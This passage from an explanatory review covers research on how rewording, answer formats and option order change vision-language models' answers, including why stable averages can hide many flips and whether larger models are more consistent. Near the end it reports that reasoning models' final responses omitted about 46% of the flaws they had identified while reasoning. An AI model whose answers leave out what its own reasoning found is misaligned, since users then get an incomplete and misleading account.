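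Changing the answer options had a larger effect. Gemini Flash got 57.2% of counting questions right with one set of options, but only 36.4% right with all three sets. The sets gave the same correct number in different forms, such as "3" and "there are 3". Part of the drop is unavoidable because a model that has to be right three times has more chances to fail, but a person who has counted three objects should recognise the answer in any of these forms.

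In *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025) had three models add visual details, such as an object's shape, or spatial details, such as where a person is standing, to 1,000 questions from VQA v2. The team used Mechanical Turk workers' answers to the new questions to check that the right answer had stayed the same.

On questions with yes/no or numerical answers, accuracy changes ranged from a 0.3% gain to a 13.1% loss. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the largest loss, on questions to which it had added spatial details itself. GPT-4o lost only 1.1% on questions to which it had added visual details. The added details keep the right answer the same but change the question's exact meaning. They also give a model more to process and could mislead it if they don't match the picture, so the losses don't measure sensitivity to rewording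 alone.

*Tinted Frames* (2026) takes open-ended questions that a model answers correctly and asks for the same information in a yes/no or multiple-choice format. Models went from right to wrong answers most often on questions about counting and about the positions of several objects. This inconsistency matters to users too, but changing the format also changes which answers are possible.

### How average scores can hide the flips

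In one test, rewording the prompt had little effect on models' scores. In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) test whether models point out flaws in a question, such as a missing image. To check the effect of wording, they gave three models 300 of these items with the original prompt, a formal version and a concise one. The share of flaws that a model detected changed by at most 2.7 percentage points, and an overall quality score changed by at most 2.9 points out of 100.

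These figures don't show how many individual results changed. With the concise prompt, for example, the share of flaws that Gemini 3 Pro detected fell from 30.7% (92 items) to 29.3% (88 items). The model could have missed four flaws it had detected before and found no new ones, or missed 34 and found 30 new ones.

If k results switch between right and wrong, and each is equally likely to go either way, the net change is typically about √k. If a fifth of the 300 results switched, k would be 60 and the net change about 8 items, or 2.6 percentage points. That is close to the largest shift in the check, so the stable averages are compatible with a good deal of instability. The typical shift was about 1.5 points, which would correspond to some 20 switches, or 7% of the results, but six comparisons are too few for a reliable estimate.

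In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tissue. The models were SlideChat, which is specialised for pathology, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and a text-only Qwen3. Rewording the questions caused no detectable change in accuracy for any of the models, but 8% to 23% of the answers changed. When the team combined rewordings with different framing sentences or an added persona, 25% changed.

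SlideChat was the most stable of the four, but it hardly used the slides. In a separate test, it answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. A model can be fairly consistent because it ignores the image, as with MedGemma-27B.

A systematic bias can also leave average accuracy unchanged. Suppose that formal wording makes a model answer "no" more often, and that "no" is the right answer to half the questions in a test. The model will gain some correct answers and lose about as many. In a hospital where most patients are healthy, the same bias would raise accuracy but also make the model miss more disease.

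Rewording questions can change a model's overall score. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording a benchmark with GPT-4o lowered the total score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 11% and raised that of LLaVA-OV-7B by 3%. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on how a test is worded.

Thakur and colleagues also found many answer flips in text-only models. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found the same in 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, so the instability doesn't come only from combining language with images.

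### Do larger and newer models flip less?

The most recent comparison of model sizes is *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, November 2026). It covers 15 open models, including the Qwen3.5 family from February 2026, and uses 19,452 multiple-choice questions about plants, animals and landmarks. Each question had a rewording, a translation, a version with the options reordered, and both a closer and a more distant photograph.

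Their main measures describe what happens inside the model, even when the answer stays the same. One of them, the margin retention score, estimates how much of the chosen answer's lead over its rivals a change takes away:

score = 1 / (1 + D), where D = lead lost / original lead

If the top answer leads by 4 points and a rewording takes away 1, D is 0.25 and the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0.5 means that the estimated loss equals the whole lead. (The full version uses the worst-affected rival and averages D over three layers.) The scores for rewording were:

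| Model family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.932 (0.8 billion parameters) | 0.957 (27 billion) |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.855 (1 billion) | 0.964 (38 billion) |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.878 (1.3 billion) | 0.905 (7 billion) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.832 (7 billion) | 0.834 (13 billion) |

The largest model in each family did better than the smallest, but scores did not always rise with size. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had the highest score, 0.976, while the 4-billion version scored lower than the smallest Qwen3.5. Among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the two newer families, Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, did better than the two older ones. Among the smallest models, however, the 1-billion InternVL3.5 scored lower than the older 1.3-billion DeepSeek-VL. Even the smallest Qwen3.5 lost less of its lead than the 13-billion LLaVA-1.5, although it answered fewer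 questions correctly.

Reordering the answer options often disrupted models more than rewording the question did. The smaller LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 0.832 to 0.412. Jimenez and colleagues found the same weakness in older models.

These scores estimate how much support an answer lost, not how often the answer changed. When Shi and colleagues compared the estimates with the actual changes, the two agreed in 85% of cases on whether the answer's lead had shrunk. The questions were also easier than most, because the team kept only facts that all four model families could already answer from text alone. Answers may change more often on questions where the models are less confident.

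Other studies give mixed evidence on whether larger models are more consistent. *PSF-Med* gives two sets of figures, which conflict on whether the larger MedGemma changes its answer more or less often than the smaller one. On the colour questions, the 26-billion-parameter InternVL was less consistent than the smaller models, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL kept its answer after 93% of rewordings, about the same as the smaller ones. On balance, the evidence suggests that newer models are usually more consistent, and that size helps within some families but does not guarantee consistency.

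Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, could be either less or more sensitive to rewording. A model that starts by restating the question in its own words could remove differences in wording, but a small difference early in a long chain of steps could also change the later ones.

The evidence is limited. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, changed its answer on 19.3% of the rewordings in the Boston part of *PSF-Med*, even though it had judged those rewordings equivalent to the originals when it filtered the benchmark. So a model may judge two questions equivalent when given both together, yet answer them differently when given each separately. Selecting hard questions probably raised this rate, but perhaps not by much, because different models tended to change their answers on different questions, with an average correlation between models of only 0.07.

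The result from Valencia is harder to interpret because GPT-5-mini's flip rate was only 8.7%, but its accuracy was 5.6%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions. Either the model was consistently wrong on an unusual selection of questions, or the marking was faulty.

In the main tests of *MMPCBench*, the final responses of five reasoning models omitted an average of 46% of the flaws that the models had identified while reasoning. A reasoning model could therefore interpret two wordings the same way and still answer them differently.
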